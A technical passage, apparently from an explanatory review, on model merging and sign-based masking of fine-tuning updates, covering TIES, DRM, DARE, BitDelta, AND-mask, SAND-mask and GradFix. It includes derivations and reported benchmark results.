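The rate of sign conflict also depends on the kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce fixed example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, trained Llama-3.1-8B in both ways on mathematics, programming, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, then merged the resulting models in pairs.

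The models trained by reinforcement learning had fewer sign conflicts between tasks than the supervised models, most clearly among their largest entries. They also lost less performance when merged. With TIES they lost 7.1% on average, compared with 19% for the supervised models. With plain averaging they lost 17%, compared with 22%.

This comparison doesn't establish that fewer conflicts led to better merges, because the two kinds of model also differed in other ways. The reinforcement-learning updates were much shorter, with a length of 0.78 for mathematics against 6.50 for supervised training, so merging disturbed the models less. When the researchers added random noise of the same length as the change that merging caused, neither kind of model suffered much. Moving the supervised models towards the merged model did harm them, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its length.

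The starting points also differed, because the researchers fine-tuned the base model on mathematics, programming and instruction following before reinforcement learning. The model would presumably keep some of these skills even if merging cancelled the later updates completely. Results were less consistent on logic puzzles and ranking, the two tasks this fine-tuning didn't cover. With TIES, reinforcement learning cut the loss on logic puzzles from 58% to 24%, but the loss on ranking was slightly larger, at 4.7% against 2.7%.

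Reinforcement learning does not always produce a low conflict rate, either. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined specialists whose updates were nearly unrelated in direction and agreed in sign only as often as chance would predict. With two models, TIES averages the entries that agree in sign and keeps the one larger in magnitude where they conflict. About half of the entries that survived trimming in both specialists conflicted, and the paper describes TIES's choice for these entries as arbitrary.

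Fewer conflicts between tasks would be a disadvantage for a consensus mask, because weight updates that a mathematics model shares with a programming model are unlikely to be specific to mathematics. In Ren and colleagues' models, agreement between tasks was strongest among the largest entries, which are also the most likely to enter a consensus mask.

### Comparing directions instead of single weights

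TIES compares entries by position, which makes sense only if a given weight has a similar role in every model. This is plausible when the models share a starting point. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that a network's internal units can be reordered without changing what it computes, but that fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights tends to preserve their order.

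Chaichana, Trachu and colleagues (2025), in *Decom-Renorm-Merge*, argue that this is not enough. Fine-tuning can rearrange features within a layer, and one unit often responds to several unrelated features. Their method, DRM, therefore merges the updates in a different set of coordinates:

1. For each layer, it places the update matrices of all tasks side by side and applies singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a series of simple patterns. This gives a set of directions common to all the tasks, and for each task a table of numbers that describes how its update uses them.
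2. It rescales each row of each task's table to length one, so that trimming cannot wipe out a whole direction.
3. It trims the tables, elects signs and takes disjoint means as TIES does, then converts the result back into ordinary weights.

With fixed settings, DRM scored 77.5 on the smaller of two image models, against 72.5 for TIES, and 88.0 against 86.1 on the larger one. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned with LoRA, it scored 69.5 against 67.1. Without the rescaling, DRM scored 73.5 on the smaller image model, so the rescaling accounts for most of the gain there. But task arithmetic beat DRM on both T5 language models, and TIES with tuned settings beat it on the larger one.

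Chaichana and colleagues then measured sign agreement as the share of models with the majority sign at each weight, averaged over weights. It was 86.6% for the smaller image model and 91.0% for Llama after ordinary trimming, but only 71.0% and 70.6% after trimming in DRM's coordinates and converting back. They concluded that a method can merge better without raising sign agreement in the original weights.

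But the two pairs of figures have different chance baselines. Ordinary trimming leaves many weights with a nonzero entry from only one model, and such a weight counts as full agreement if the calculation ignores zeros. If trimming kept a random 20% of entries, each equally likely to be positive or negative, the expected agreement would be 85% for the eight image tasks and 90% for the five Llama tasks. Converting back from DRM's coordinates fills in most of the zeros, which lowers the baselines to 64% and 69%.

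| | Measured agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Image model, ordinary trimming | 86.6% | 85% |
| Image model, DRM | 71.0% | 64% |
| Llama, ordinary trimming | 91.0% | 90% |
| Llama, DRM | 70.6% | 69% |

The measured values fit well with a calculation that ignores zeros. If the calculation did ignore them, the lower agreement under DRM mostly results from having more nonzero entries to compare. Agreement exceeds chance by slightly more under DRM than under ordinary trimming. The figures for ordinary trimming are also less impressive than they look, because they exceed chance by only one or two points.

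DRM's better merges are still informative because DRM uses the same trimming and voting as TIES and changes only the coordinates. If a behaviour depends on directions that combine many weights, the sign of any single weight may be weak evidence of it, and two updates could share such a direction while differing in sign at many individual weights.

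## If most of an update can be dropped at random, which entries matter?

A behaviour that depends on many weights together might survive the loss of most of the individual changes. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, tested this by deleting 90% of the entries in fine-tuning updates at random and enlarging the rest to compensate. Many of the models performed about as well as before. Even if almost any tenth of the entries is enough, a consensus mask could still find entries that matter more than others, because random dropping can also work when only a small minority of entries carries the behaviour.

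### Drop and rescale

Their method, DARE, works on a finished update and needs no data or further training:

1. It sets each entry of the update to zero with probability p.
2. It multiplies every surviving entry by 1/(1 − p).
3. It adds the result to the pretrained weights.

With p = 0.9, about one entry in ten is kept and multiplied by ten. An entry of +0.001 becomes either 0 or +0.01.

The effect is easiest to follow for one output of one layer. The layer multiplies each input xⱼ by a weight and adds up the products, so fine-tuning changes the output by

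h = Σⱼ cⱼ, where cⱼ = Δⱼxⱼ

Here cⱼ is the contribution of a single entry. After DARE, the change is

ĥ = Σⱼ mⱼcⱼ/(1 − p)

where mⱼ is 1 if the entry survives and 0 if it does not. The average of mⱼ is 1 − p, which the rescaling cancels:

E[ĥ] = Σⱼ (1 − p)cⱼ/(1 − p) = h

This is essentially the proof that Yu and colleagues give. It shows that the output is right on average over many random draws. But a model gets only one draw, as Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, point out, so the size of the error in a single draw also matters. Each mⱼ has variance p(1 − p), and the rescaling divides this by (1 − p)². Because the draws are independent, the variances add up:

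Var(ĥ) = (p/(1 − p)) Σⱼ cⱼ²

The typical error is the square root of this. At p = 0.9 it is three times the square root of the summed squares, and at p = 0.99 about ten times.

Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs, as many layers of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 do, and each entry contributes either +c or −c. At p = 0.9 the typical error is 3 × 64c = 192c. If all the contributions have the same sign, the total change is 4,096c and the error is about 5% of it. If the signs are random, the contributions largely cancel and leave a change of around 64c, so the error is about three times as large as the change.

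When the contributions have the same sign, the relative error shrinks as their number grows:

| Equal contributions with the same sign | Typical error, 90% dropped | Typical error, 99% dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 315% |
| 100 | 30% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 31% |
| 4,096 | 5% | 16% |

### How much real models tolerated

Yu and colleagues applied DARE to BERT, RoBERTa and several Llama-based models for following instructions, mathematics and programming. Dropping 90% of the entries usually had little effect on scores, and larger models could lose more entries. With 99% dropped, the 70-billion-weight version of WizardMath, a mathematics fine-tune of Llama 2, still did well on school mathematics problems, while the 7-billion and 13-billion versions failed. Wider layers cannot fully explain this difference. The largest model's layers are twice as wide as the smallest's, which reduces the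 relative error by a factor of 1.4 at most, whereas dropping 99% instead of 90% raises it by a factor of 3.3.

The 70-billion-parameter version of WizardLM, an instruction-following model, was an exception and did much worse with 90% of its update dropped. Yu and colleagues suggest that following instructions is a harder task that needs more of the update.

Without rescaling, dropping 30% or 40% of the entries did noticeable damage. When the researchers dropped 90% of the entries in WizardMath-7B's update, the cosine similarity between its internal activations before and after stayed above 0.95 with rescaling but fell to about 0.68 without it. Dropping that much without rescaling leaves almost no update, so 0.68 roughly indicates how far fine-tuning had moved the activations. If the contributions had mostly cancelled, DARE's error would have been three times that movement and its cosine similarity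 would have been below 0.68, so many of the contributions in this model seem to add up rather than cancel.

On WizardCoder-Python-13B, DARE worked or failed depending on which earlier model was subtracted to compute the update. WizardCoder is a fine-tune of Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with further pretraining on 500 billion tokens (short pieces of text), mostly code. When the update was measured from Code Llama, most of its entries were below 0.0002, and DARE worked. Measured from Llama 2, entries often exceeded 0.01 and reached around 0.03, and dropping just 10% of them reduced the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 63.4 to zero. The finished model was the same in both cases, so tolerance of random dropping depends on the update and not only on the model's behaviour.

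The variance formula makes this failure less surprising. The error grows in proportion to the size of the entries, and the other fine-tunes of Llama 2 mostly had entries below 0.002. With the same inputs, dropping 10% of an update with entries of 0.03 causes as much error as dropping 96% of an update with entries of 0.002.

### Was it the dropping or the rescaling?

When DARE fails after dropping 99% of entries, the remaining 1% may contain too little of the behaviour, or multiplying them by 100 may add too much noise. Deng and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by keeping a random 1% of entries and choosing a smaller multiplier.

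BERT fine-tuned to classify sentiment had 90.3% accuracy. Dropping 99% of the update with DARE reduced this to 51.0%, about as good as guessing. Accuracy was 85.6% with a smaller multiplier for the remaining entries, tuned on held-out examples, and 89.6% with a separate multiplier for each layer. On a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the score fell from 56.2 to 4.3 with DARE and recovered to 53.1 with separate multipliers. A random 1% of the update was therefore enough for these tasks, and most of the damage came from the rescaling. The recovery was only partial for MetaMath-7B, a mathematics model that scored 65.5 with its full update, 0 with DARE at 99% and 34.9 with a tuned multiplier.

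The best multiplier depends on how far the contributions cancel. If the survivors are multiplied by 1/q, the expected squared error is

(1 − (1 − p)/q)² (Σⱼ cⱼ)² + (p(1 − p)/q²) Σⱼ cⱼ²

The first term is the loss from making the change too small, and the second is the noise from random dropping. Their sum is lowest at

q = 1 − p + p Σⱼ cⱼ² / (Σⱼ cⱼ)²

When thousands of equal contributions have the same sign, the last term is close to zero and DARE's multiplier is nearly optimal. When the signs are random, q is about 1, so not enlarging the surviving entries at all works best.

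For BERT at p = 0.99, Deng and colleagues found that the output changed least when q was about 0.033 for sentiment and 0.018 for grammar, compared with DARE's 0.01. If the formula for one output held for the whole network, these values would correspond to about 40 and 120 equal contributions of the same sign. DARE's typical error would then be about 1.5 and 0.9 times the change from fine-tuning, which is large enough to explain why both models failed.

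### Random dropping compared with trimming

Trimming, the first step of TIES-merging, also removes most of an update, but it keeps the entries with the largest magnitudes. MetaMath-7B scored 58.2 on school mathematics when DARE kept a random 5% of the entries, but only 22.8 when Deng and colleagues kept the largest 5%. Yu and colleagues also found that DARE did better in most of their comparisons.

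DARE enlarges the entries it keeps and trimming does not, so comparing the two doesn't show that large entries matter no more than small ones. In a Gaussian update, the largest 5% of entries account for 28% of the squared length. Keeping only these entries moves the model 28% as far in the direction of the original update, while DARE moves it the full distance on average.

Applying DARE's multiplier to a trimmed update causes the opposite problem. Yu and colleagues tried this with 70% of the entries removed, and a 7-billion-weight model's score on school mathematics fell from 46.7 to 0.4. If the entries are Gaussian, the largest 30% account for 78% of the squared length, so multiplying them by 3.3 would move the model 2.6 times as far in the original update's direction as the full update does.

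Comparing the two selections without rescaling is fairer. Deng and colleagues did this for MetaMath-llema-7B, whose training included a large body of mathematical text. The entries in its update averaged 0.017 in size, versus 0.0007 for MetaMath-7B. The full model scored 64.5.

| Share of entries removed | Smallest removed | Random, no rescaling | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.0 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
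| 30% | 61.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Large entries clearly mattered more than average ones here. This is expected, because the smallest half of the entries in a Gaussian update make up only about 7% of its squared length.

Trimming and DARE also treat unchanged weights differently. In the model of Khan and colleagues, who included DARE in their comparison of merging methods, 81% of the weights that represent individual words had not changed. Trimming those weights to the largest 20% of changes would remove none of the changes, whereas DARE would still delete nine tenths of them.

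### Edits that cancel and edits that add up

DARE chooses entries without regard to what they do. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, examined what happens when the choice is not random. They approximate the effect of any edit on the loss as

change in loss ≈ Σᵢ eᵢgᵢ

where eᵢ is the edit to weight i and gᵢ is the slope of the loss at that weight, averaged over the course of the edit. With random dropping, the positive and negative terms roughly cancel.

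They then generalised DARE by multiplying a random share p of the entries by a number k and the rest by (1 − kp)/(1 − p), which keeps the average multiplier at 1. DARE, which deletes the random share, is the case k = 0. To make the split non-random, they applied k to all the negative entries and the other multiplier to all the positive ones. In a third version, they split the entries by the sign of each entry times its gradient. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics.

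| k | Random split | Split by sign of entry | Split by sign of entry × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76.4 | 74.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.7 | 75.9 | 75.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.9 | 76.2 | 76.0 | 26.8 |
| 1.1 | 75.9 | 75.6 | 0.2 |
| 1.3 | 75.4 | 74.9 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 | 75.6 | 74.8 | 0.0 |

Treating positive and negative entries differently had little effect. An entry's sign gives only the direction its weight moved, and moving that way may raise or lower the loss, so the effects still cancel. Splitting the entries by the sign of the product makes their effects on the loss add up instead of cancelling. If half the products are negative, k = 0.9 changes each entry by only 10%, yet accuracy fell by almost two thirds. Small coordinated edits to all the entries can do far more harm than deleting most of them at random.

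Tang and colleagues take this as confirmation of their formula, but the results for k above 1 do not fit it well. For those values, the formula predicts a lower loss, because the edit enlarges the entries whose further movement would reduce the loss and shrinks the others, but accuracy collapsed. This is probably because so many coordinated changes take the model beyond the region where the gradients are accurate.

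Tang and colleagues also tried negative values of k, which reverse the signs of randomly chosen entries. Some of these models performed about as well as the original, which led them to question whether signs are critical and to suggest that the collective behaviour of the entries matters instead. The same variance calculation as before predicts this tolerance, since the variance is (1 − k)² times that of DARE at the same p. Reversing 10% of the signs and multiplying the other entries by 1.22 therefore produces a typical error less than a quarter as large as dropping 90% of the entries does.

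Yadav and colleagues found that reversing signs was harmful, but they did not enlarge the other entries to compensate. Without compensation, reversing a share p of the signs leaves on average only 1 − 2p of the original change, which is zero when p is one half, so the two results are compatible. Few individual signs need to be right if the errors are random and the total change stays about the same size.

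### Keeping only the signs

*BitDelta* compresses each entry of an update to one bit by keeping only its sign, along with a scale for each matrix. It first sets each scale to the average absolute size of the matrix's entries, which minimises the squared error. It then adjusts the scales to match the compressed model's outputs to those of the full fine-tune on 800 short passages of general web text.

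One-bit compression changes an update less than DARE does. If the entries are Gaussian, the compressed update has a cosine of 0.80 with the original, while an update with 90% of its entries dropped has a cosine of 0.32. The success of one-bit compression therefore doesn't show that signs contain information that other summaries of an update would miss. Tang and colleagues also found that magnitudes drawn at random around the average worked about as well as a single shared value.

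The few remaining scales can matter a lot. Llama 2-70B Chat scored 52.8 on a truthfulness benchmark, and its pretrained model scored 44.8. Keeping only the signs of the update and one unadjusted scale per matrix lowered the chat model's score to 41.6, below the pretrained model's. Adjusting those scales raised it to 51.4.

The separate row or column scales in *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* added at most 0.7 points to the average score over one scale per matrix, and on one of the three models they added nothing. That paper's five benchmarks of science questions and common sense may not be a demanding test of whether a compressed model keeps what it learned in fine-tuning. On a similar set of benchmarks in *BitDelta*, the pretrained Llama 2-7B averaged 60.5 and its chat version 59.8, so a compressed model could match the chat version's score even if it had lost most of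 what it learned in fine-tuning.

Both kinds of compression work less well after heavy fine-tuning. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *D-QRELO*, trained Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics datasets of increasing size. The average entry in the update grew from 0.0005 with 100,000 examples to 0.0021 with 14 million. They then compressed several heavily fine-tuned models, including versions of Qwen3. On average, random dropping at one eighth of the original size lost 86% of the score gain from fine-tuning. Keeping the largest entries lost 53%, and *BitDelta* lost 56% at one sixteenth of the original size.

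Adding a low-rank correction to the signs cut the loss to 6%, at one eighth of the original size. Such a correction can describe only patterns that many weights share, so much of what the signs missed was in those patterns rather than in unrelated details of single entries.

### Dispensable and irrelevant entries

An entry is dispensable if the behaviour survives without it, and irrelevant if it contributes nothing to the behaviour. In the example of 4,096 equal contributions with the same sign, DARE can remove a random 90% with an error of about 5%, much as an opinion poll can estimate a whole population's views from a small random sample. Every entry in the example is dispensable, but none is irrelevant, because each supplies an equal part of the change.

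Dropping entries without rescaling does harm, which shows that some of the dropped entries contributed but not how many. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1% of the entries in a 7-billion-weight model carry the behaviour and the rest are noise. DARE at 90% keeps about 7 million of the 70 million signal entries and multiplies them by ten, so their total contribution stays roughly the same. The behaviour could survive just as well if all 7 billion entries carried an equal part of it. Random dropping can therefore succeed in both cases, and in the first there would be a small set of signal entries for a consensus mask to find.

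If a behaviour survives random dropping, that is evidence that it doesn't depend on a handful of particular entries. DARE at 90% deletes each entry with 90% probability, so if ten entries supplied all of an important change, the typical error would be about as large as the change. With a thousand entries the error would be only 9%, although a thousand is still a tiny share of a large model. A behaviour can therefore depend on a small group of entries without depending on any particular one of them.

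Deng and colleagues may have found a small set of entries that matter in MetaMath-llema-7B. When they removed the entries that act on one of the model's 4,096 internal dimensions, about 0.02% of each affected matrix, accuracy fell from 64.5 to 48.0. When they did the same for five other dimensions with unusually large activations, accuracy was between 61.0 and 65.5. They chose all six dimensions by the size of the activations, not by the size or sign of the entries.

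The premise that a behaviour needs the same weights to move in the same direction each time is too strong for updates that tolerate having most of their entries dropped at random, because many different sets of changes are sufficient. Two DARE copies of one update, made with different random draws at p = 0.9, can both preserve the behaviour, even though only a tenth of the entries that survive in one copy also survive in the other and the cosine between the copies is about 0.1. Separate training runs may still move the same weights, since they start from the same model and follow gradients computed on the same data.

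## What does a mask that keeps only sign-consistent gradients select?

Models trained in separate runs on the same data can also learn the same accidental patterns. Parascandolo and colleagues designed the AND-mask to exclude such patterns by requiring gradient signs to agree across environments. In their experiments, they directly compared gradient entries whose signs agreed with those whose signs disagreed.

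### Averaging and agreement

Standard training averages the gradients of all examples, so a weight change that helps a lot in one environment and does nothing in the others is still included, at a reduced size. Parascandolo and colleagues compare this to a logical OR, because a pattern counts if it helps in any environment, whereas requiring agreement works like a logical AND, because the pattern has to help in all of them.

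They give the example of two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with red arrows showing the right moves and the other with handwritten solutions. A learner could solve every puzzle in both books by following the arrows and the notes, but this wouldn't help with a third book without these markings. Either book can teach chess, but neither can teach the other's shortcut.

Averaging tends to favour shortcuts because it reduces the total loss as fast as possible, and shortcuts are often quicker to learn than the real rule. Once the loss is low, the gradients are small and there is little pressure to learn anything else.

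The researchers first considered replacing the average with a geometric mean, which is large only if every gradient is large. For gradients of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.3. But a geometric mean is undefined when signs differ, and a single zero would stop the weight from moving. Common optimisers also rescale each weight's step, so most of the difference in size would be lost. The researchers therefore kept the ordinary average and used the signs only to decide which of its entries to apply.

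### The mask on random gradients

With d environments, the mask for weight j is

mⱼ = 1 if |Σₑ sign(gₑⱼ)| ≥ τd, and 0 otherwise

where gₑⱼ is the gradient entry from environment e and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If t of the signs match and d − t are opposite, the sum is 2t − d in size, so the entry passes when t is at least d(τ + 1)/2. Setting τ to 0 gives ordinary averaging, and setting it to 1 requires unanimity.

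With ten environments and τ = 0.8, at least nine signs must match, which random signs do only 2.1% of the time.

The mask applies the average gradient, so the majority does not always determine the direction of the update. Suppose nine environments have a gradient of +0.01 at some weight and the tenth has −0.20. The entry passes, but the average is −0.011, so the weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss only in the tenth environment. This can't happen when τ is 1.

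Parascandolo and colleagues proved that the mask suppresses pure noise much faster than plain averaging does as environments are added. If the gradients are independent Gaussian noise, the squared length of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of environments. The squared length of the masked average shrinks exponentially in d, as long as the threshold τ requires more than a bare majority. At τ = 0.8, going from ten environments to twenty halves the squared length without the mask and divides it by about 57 with the mask. The result does not cover accidental patterns that several environments share, because the gradients from those patterns would not be independent.

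### Spirals with shortcuts

The researchers built an artificial two-class dataset with known shortcuts to test the mask. Two numbers in each example give its position on one of two interlocking spirals. The spiral determines the class in every environment, but the boundary between the spirals is hard to learn. Another 32 numbers contain a shortcut, a random pattern whose signs are all reversed for one of the classes. Each environment has its own pattern.

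With 32 environments, a simple linear rule based on the shortcuts can still classify all the training examples. In the test examples, random numbers replace the shortcuts, so a model that relies on the shortcuts does no better than guessing.

The AND-mask was the only method to reach perfect test accuracy. Networks with standard safeguards against overfitting, such as dropout and penalties on large weights, stayed at chance level. Plain averaging did not learn the spirals until the researchers provided 1,024 environments.

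This dataset suits a mask that works on single weights. At the start of training, the gradient of a weight attached to a shortcut input takes its sign from the environment's pattern, so the sign varies at random between environments. The gradients of weights attached to the spiral inputs don't reverse in this way. A shortcut and a real rule would be harder for the mask to separate if they used the same weights.

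The researchers also examined which gradients the mask let through. Using an untrained network and 16 environments, they shuffled the spiral inputs among the examples so that only the shortcuts were informative, and computed the gradient. They then shuffled the shortcuts instead to isolate the spiral gradient. The unmasked gradient had a correlation of about 0.4 with the spiral gradient, but the shortcuts dominated it. Raising the mask's agreement threshold suppressed the shortcut signal, and when nearly all environments had to agree on the sign, most of the remaining entries reflected the spirals. A reversed mask, which kept only entries with conflicting signs, sharply lowered the correlation with the spiral gradient.

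Sign agreement can therefore pick out meaningful entries, at least when the accidental patterns vary independently between environments. The comparison covers only single gradients before training, so it doesn't show that the signs of a finished update would separate meaningful entries from accidental ones as well.

### Single images as environments

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with no natural division into environments. Parascandolo and colleagues treated each image as its own environment and trained on 80 at a time. With random labels, a network could fit the training data only by memorising it. Networks trained with plain gradient averaging did this, but raising the threshold even slightly prevented memorisation. With the correct labels, the masked network still learned and generalised to new images, although its accuracy declined at higher thresholds.

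In a second test, a quarter of the labels were shuffled. The best threshold was 0.2, which requires at least 48 of 80 signs to match. Random signs reach that level of agreement about 9% of the time. The network trained with plain averaging memorised the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new images peaked early and then fell. The network trained with the mask improved slowly but steadily. On the mislabelled training images, it matched the false labels less often than chance, because it usually predicted the true category.

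These tests show that the mask can prevent a network from memorising individual examples. They provide less evidence about shortcuts, because an accidental pattern that most of the images share would still pass through the mask.

The researchers also tried the mask on CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels. They trained a network to copy an expert program's moves on 64 levels and tested it on 2,000 others. This version of the mask compared gradient signs over successive steps, each on a different level. They ran 1,024 trials of training settings for each method, and the ten best masked runs had a lower test loss than the ten best unmasked ones. The loss measured how closely the network matched the expert's choices, not how well it played.

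### Stalled training

A strict mask can also stop training. In *SAND-mask*, Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021) point out that when all signs must match, a weight is updated for only two of the possible sign combinations, or 2 of 1,024 with ten environments. They call the regions where a weight receives no update "dead zones". Momentum, which carries part of earlier steps forward, can take the optimiser through a dead zone. Without momentum, the AND-mask failed on the spirals.

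Shahtalebi and colleagues also found that results depended heavily on the starting weights and worsened when they added noise to the spiral inputs. The mask compares the signs of gradients and ignores their size, so a small disturbance can flip the sign of a tiny gradient and block the weight's update.

Their alternative, the SAND-mask, gives each entry a weight between 0 and 1:

m = max(0, tanh((A − τ)/σ²))

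A is the absolute value of the average sign, and σ² is the variance of the gradients across environments divided by the square of their mean. If all ten signs match and τ is 0.8, then A − τ is 0.2. The entry gets a weight of 0.96 when the gradients are similar in size (σ² = 0.1) but only 0.20 when they vary widely (σ² = 1). Entries with A at or below τ still get zero, so avoiding dead zones requires a lower τ.

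Shahtalebi and colleagues compared the masks with plain averaging on the spirals, this time with 16 environments, and on DomainBed, a benchmark for image recognition under changed conditions. For example, a model might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then classify sketches. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the DomainBed figures averaged over seven datasets.

| Data | Training settings chosen on | Plain averaging | AND-mask | SAND-mask |
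|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed | Training environments | 66.6 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| DomainBed | Test environment | 68.7 | 67.5 | 67.2 |
| Spirals | Training environments | 45.8 | 88.0 | 49.2 |
| Spirals | Test environment | 94.2 | 97.3 | 91.1 |

Neither mask beat plain averaging on DomainBed overall. The SAND-mask did better on one dataset, in which the colour of handwritten digits is a misleading clue. It scored 62.3 on that dataset with settings chosen on the test environment, compared with 57.8 for plain averaging and 58.6 for the AND-mask.

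The spirals results also qualify the earlier success. Plain averaging scored 94.2 with settings chosen on the test environment, whereas Parascandolo and colleagues had found no settings for their standard networks that clearly beat chance. The AND-mask's main advantage in this second experiment was that researchers could find good settings for it without using test data.

The small number of environments probably contributed to the poor DomainBed results. Most of its datasets have four environments, with one reserved for testing, leaving three for training. Among three nonzero signs, at least two always match, so the mask either lets every entry through or requires unanimity. Random signs are unanimous 25% of the time, so even requiring unanimity is a weak filter, but it also blocks many updates that might have been useful.

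*Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021) argues that the AND-mask does poorly on real data because it has dead zones and ignores gradient magnitudes. The paper's method instead measures how much the gradients of individual examples vary within each environment, and penalises differences in that variance between environments. It beat plain averaging on all five of DomainBed's real-image datasets. So consistency between environments can be useful, but the sign of the average gradient may be a poor way to measure it.

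### Moving an update to another model

More recently, researchers have used gradient signs to reuse an update on a different pretrained model. When a developer releases a new version of a model, adding the old version's fine-tuning update to it usually achieves little. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, keep only the entries that would reduce the new model's loss. Their method, GradFix, has three steps:

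1. It computes the new model's gradient on a few labelled examples of the task.
2. It takes a majority vote of the gradient signs at each weight.
3. It adds the entries of the old update that point against the voted gradient, multiplied by a constant.

If the vote gives the right signs, then to a first approximation every entry the mask keeps lowers the loss. Tang and colleagues had shown with coordinated edits that the same principle can cause harm.

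Rinaldi and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP with the same architecture but different pretraining data. The table gives average accuracy on five image tasks, with one labelled example per class for GradFix and its variants.

| Update added to the new model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.4 |
| Whole old update | 54.8 |
| Old entries that match the estimated signs (GradFix) | 64.5 |
| Old magnitudes with the estimated signs | 64.2 |
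| Random update, keeping entries that match the estimated signs | 54.8 |
| Old entries that match the signs of the new model's own fine-tune | 85.7 |
| Old magnitudes with the signs of the new model's own fine-tune | 92.9 |
| The new model's own fine-tune | 94.7 |

GradFix gained about ten points, compared with about five from fine-tuning the new model on the same few examples. With 50 examples per class, GradFix was still ahead on this model, by 68.2 to 66.3, but slightly behind on a larger model.

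It's less clear that agreement between the old update and the gradient explains the gain. Taking every sign from the gradient and only the magnitudes from the old update worked almost as well, at 64.2. A random update, filtered as in GradFix to keep only entries that should lower the loss, gained almost nothing. The useful information in the old update therefore seems to be mostly how far each weight moved.

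Rinaldi and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that directions transfer between models and magnitudes do not. They base this on a variant that scored only 55.3. It multiplies each entry of the old update by the tanh of the product of that entry and the matching entry from the new model's own fine-tune. But with their learning rate of 0.00001 and 2,000 steps, no weight can change by much more than 0.02, so these products are at most about 0.0004. The variant therefore removes nearly the whole update, which would explain the low score whether or not magnitudes transfer.

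They also took updates for the same task from five different pretrained models and added them to a sixth. Merging the updates with TIES reduced accuracy to 9.6%. Applying the gradient mask to each update before merging with TIES gave 67.1%. When models have different starting points, the signs of one model's updates evidently don't predict another's well, even on the same task.

### Gradients from different wordings

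Language models often answer the same question differently when its wording changes. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tried to reduce this by treating wordings much as the AND-mask treats environments. At each step, the method computes a separate gradient for each wording of the same examples and merges the gradients by sign. Prompt-TIES applies the three steps of TIES to these gradients, but trims only the smallest 20% of the entries. Prompt-DARE replaces the trimming with DARE's drop-and-rescale, also at 20%. Because both methods can usually choose a sign for each weight, they largely avoid dead zones, but they also update weights on which the wordings are almost evenly split.

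In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the gradients for different wordings had an average cosine of 0.54, but at 57% of the weights at least two wordings had gradients with opposite signs. These figures are largely compatible, because the training sets averaged about five wordings each, and five Gaussian gradients with pairwise cosines of 0.5 would have at least one sign conflict at two thirds of the weights.

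Sadrieh then measured how much each example's score varied between wordings, leaving out examples the model never solved. The table compares the new methods with a plain average of the same gradients. Lower variance means more consistent answers.

| Model | Plain average | Prompt-TIES | Prompt-DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 0.119 | 0.067 | 0.063 |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion weights | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
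| Llama, 8 billion weights, LoRA | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| Qwen, 8 billion weights, LoRA | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.033 |

On the two small models, the variance fell by almost half with little loss in average score, except that Prompt-DARE lowered Llama's average by about two points. These scores measured how closely a generated answer matched the reference text. When Sadrieh instead had the models rank a fixed set of answers, the variance fell only from 0.170 to 0.151 with Prompt-TIES on the small Llama model and hardly changed on the small Qwen model. The methods may therefore have made the form of the answers more consistent without making the models much more consistent in which answer they chose.

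Sadrieh attributes the weaker results on the large models to LoRA, arguing that LoRA updates don't share a common coordinate system. That is a known problem for separately trained LoRA models, but here all the gradients at a given step belong to the same two matrices, so their entries correspond. The large models also had much less variance to remove, and the experiment did not separate the effect of size from that of LoRA.

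### Changing the data or changing the seed

The AND-mask can remove accidental patterns because they differ between environments. Its gradients can be written as

gₑ = s + aₑ

where s is the part that all environments share and aₑ comes from the accidental patterns of environment e. If the aₑ have different signs at a weight where s is small, the mask blocks the change.

Runs that differ only in seed all train on the whole dataset, so each follows a gradient of roughly s + ā plus its own noise, where ā is the average of the accidental parts. A vote between seeds can remove the noise, but it cannot separate ā from s, because both are the same in every run. ā may be small, but with 32 independent patterns of equal strength, as in the spirals data, it is still about 18% as large as a typical aₑ.

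Parascandolo and colleagues kept the best of five runs for each number of environments, but plain averaging still failed on the spirals with fewer than 1,024 environments. Repeating the training did not help because every run had the same shortcuts available.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the consensus mask is for. If a model labels complaints as urgent because they contain exclamation marks, the weights that detect exclamation marks help produce that behaviour, and a mask meant to locate it should include them. The only mistake would be to conclude that those weights recognise urgency.

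An AND-mask also needs suitable environments. Parascandolo and colleagues discuss photographs of cows, 80% of which show grass. If each photograph is its own environment, those without grass could in principle show that grass is not what makes the label correct. If every photograph showed a cow on grass, the mask would keep the features of grass along with those of cows. A strict mask can also remove too much, because a few images mislabelled "cow" could lead it to discard the features of cows.

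A researcher could bring the two approaches closer by giving each run a different environment as well as a different seed. Accidental patterns would then be less likely to produce the same sign in every run, but drift common to all runs would remain.

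## How far do repeated runs agree, and about what?

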